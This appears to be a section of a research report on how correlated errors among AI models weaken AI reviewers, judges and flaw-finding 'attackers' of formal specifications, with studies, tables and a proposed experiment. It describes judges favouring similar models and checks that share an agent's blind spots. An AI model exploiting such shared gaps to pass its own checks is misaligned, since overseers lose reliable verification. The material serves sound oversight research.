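Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would give the right answer to 64% of the questions and the same wrong answer to 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), about 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to each option, not just its chosen answer.

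Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models resembling them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An AI judge that decides whether a witness exposes a real flaw could similarly favour an author that resembles it.

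Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. One possible reason is that weak models shared simple mistakes, such as choosing a slow algorithm, that strong ones avoided. The measures also differ, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. None of these studies includes the strongest current models, so it isn't clear which trend applies to them.

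Models also make similar errors outside tests and code. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

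*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two faulty AI-written formal specifications for the same task had the same wrong meaning. When models wrote both in SMT-LIB, a language for automatic solvers, the rate was 25.2% on one set of programming tasks and 10.1% on another. When they wrote each pair in two deliberately different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Using two languages is an easy way to get some variety from one model, but more than half of the shared errors remained.

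A model's family is a poor guide to which other models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors as fact-checkers than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking helped most when its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced, though the experiment had only six arrangements. A team choosing attackers could test several candidates on a set of known flaws and pick two that miss different ones.

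### Reviewers from the same family and from others

Studies of review test more directly whether an outsider helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check each other's answers on nine benchmarks. They measured a checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all answers. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the checker adds 15 percentage points.

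The gain was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 such pieces and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and fresh sessions of Claude then reviewed them. Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%).

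In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The formula for unequal attackers gives a correlation of about 0.31.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude's scores also varied from 29 to 56 errors in a single run, and the scoring may have understated its performance. The software matched each report to a Korean description of the error, but in the run used for the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

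Claude best balanced finding errors with avoiding false alarms on code, but all the other models did better than Claude on tutorials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, had no overall advantage over a fresh Claude session, so coming from a different model family did not make up for its limited ability.

Outsiders also raised false alarms about things they didn't recognise. In 136 cases, a reviewer appears to have reported that a tool or feature did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data.

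A panel from several families can still have a gap in common. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, gave four AI reviewers five short programs, each of which broke a professional rule that the code did not reveal. The reviewers had no specification and examined each program five times. The table gives the number of times each one noticed the bug:

| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
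|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aviation program had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which should be 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. Claude wrongly identified the swapped values as the official ones every time. The panel caught this bug only because it included Gemini. In 20 attempts, no reviewer noticed that the medical program accepted the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid.

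Amazon Q ran on a version of Claude but missed the ship-number bug that Claude caught every time, so members of one family can differ a lot. Executable specifications caught all five bugs, although their author knew what the bugs were. Switching reviewers doesn't help if none of the models learned the relevant rule. Models that reproduce the textbook version of Raft could share a similar gap.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) warns that differences between families can be partly due to chance. In the comparison it describes, Codex and Claude reported different defects in the same code, but each model ran only once. The same model also reports different defects from one run to the next, so measuring the effect of family requires repeated runs within each family.

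The same paper cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios that varied the evidence as well as the models. Different models voting after reading the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the sources of evidence were independent. An attacker that reads user complaints or the original standard may therefore add more than another model that reads only the author's documents.

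### When the outsider is weaker

A capable reviewer from the same model family as the program's author can do better than a weaker reviewer from another family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed programs for 116 contest problems. The reviewer could not run the program and returned either the original or a corrected version.

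| Author | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own programs made no difference overall, but GPT-5.5's review made them worse, repairing three faulty programs and breaking 13 that had worked. Review by either model improved GPT-5.5's programs, but no combination of writer and reviewer did better than Claude working alone.

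These results are a reason not to let a weaker model rewrite a stronger one's work. They matter less for attacks, because an attacker submits a witness and doesn't change the specification. If GPT-5.5 had needed to supply an input on which each of Claude's programs failed, running the programs on those inputs would have exposed the false alarms. The main drawback of a weak attacker is then the time people spend on its reports.

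But a team that can run only two attackers may still do better with two copies of the strong model. Suppose the strong model misses 20% of flaws and the two copies' misses have a correlation of 0.6. Together they miss 13.6%. Suppose also that a weaker model from another family misses 60%. Pairing it with the strong model leaves 12% of the flaws unfound if their misses are independent, but 15.9% if the correlation is 0.2. The mixed pair finds more flaws only if the correlation is below about 0.08, much lower than the 0.31 in Song's experiment.

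### An experiment with flawed variants

None of these experiments compares attackers on formal specifications in a way that separates the effect of model family from that of ability. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a test that comes closer. It studies the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task, and requires that the agent can't alter them. The agent's work and the check can still contain the same mistake, particularly if one model wrote both. In companion work, two instances of one model both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

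In the proposed experiment, model A writes flawed variants of a piece of work. Researchers then run checks written by A and by model B on those variants and compare how many escape each model's checks. With formal specifications, the variants would be programs that violate the intent, and the checks would be specifications that A and B had written from the same request. A flawed program that meets a specification would escape that check and demonstrate a loophole in the specification.

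If more of A's programs escape A's specifications than B's, shared training could be the reason, but B may also just write better specifications. B should therefore write flawed programs too. Suppose these are the shares that escape:

| | A's specifications | B's specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs by A | 30% | 20% |
| Flawed programs by B | 22% | 18% |

On average, 24% escape when the same model wrote both the program and the specification, and 21% escape when different models did, so shared training accounts for only 3 points. The top row alone suggests a 10-point effect, but B's specifications also do better on B's own programs. The researchers would need several runs of each model to know whether the 3-point difference is more than chance.

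The source of the flaws can greatly affect how many the checks catch. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their own checks until the checks caught all 209 flawed variants. They then froze the checks and generated a new kind of variant, changing the method of producing flaws but not the model, and 14 of 60 escaped.

The experiment could also find little effect even if shared training is a serious problem, because A can deliberately plant only flaws that it comes up with, which excludes those in a shared blind spot. A better comparison would not fix this. Song's comparison may have the same weakness, because Claude planted the errors that it later reviewed.

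Researchers could avoid this by asking A and B to write specifications as well as they can, and then having each model attack both sets. The flaws would be the models' natural mistakes. But counting the flaws that both attackers missed would require human experts to find them first, which would make the experiment much more expensive.
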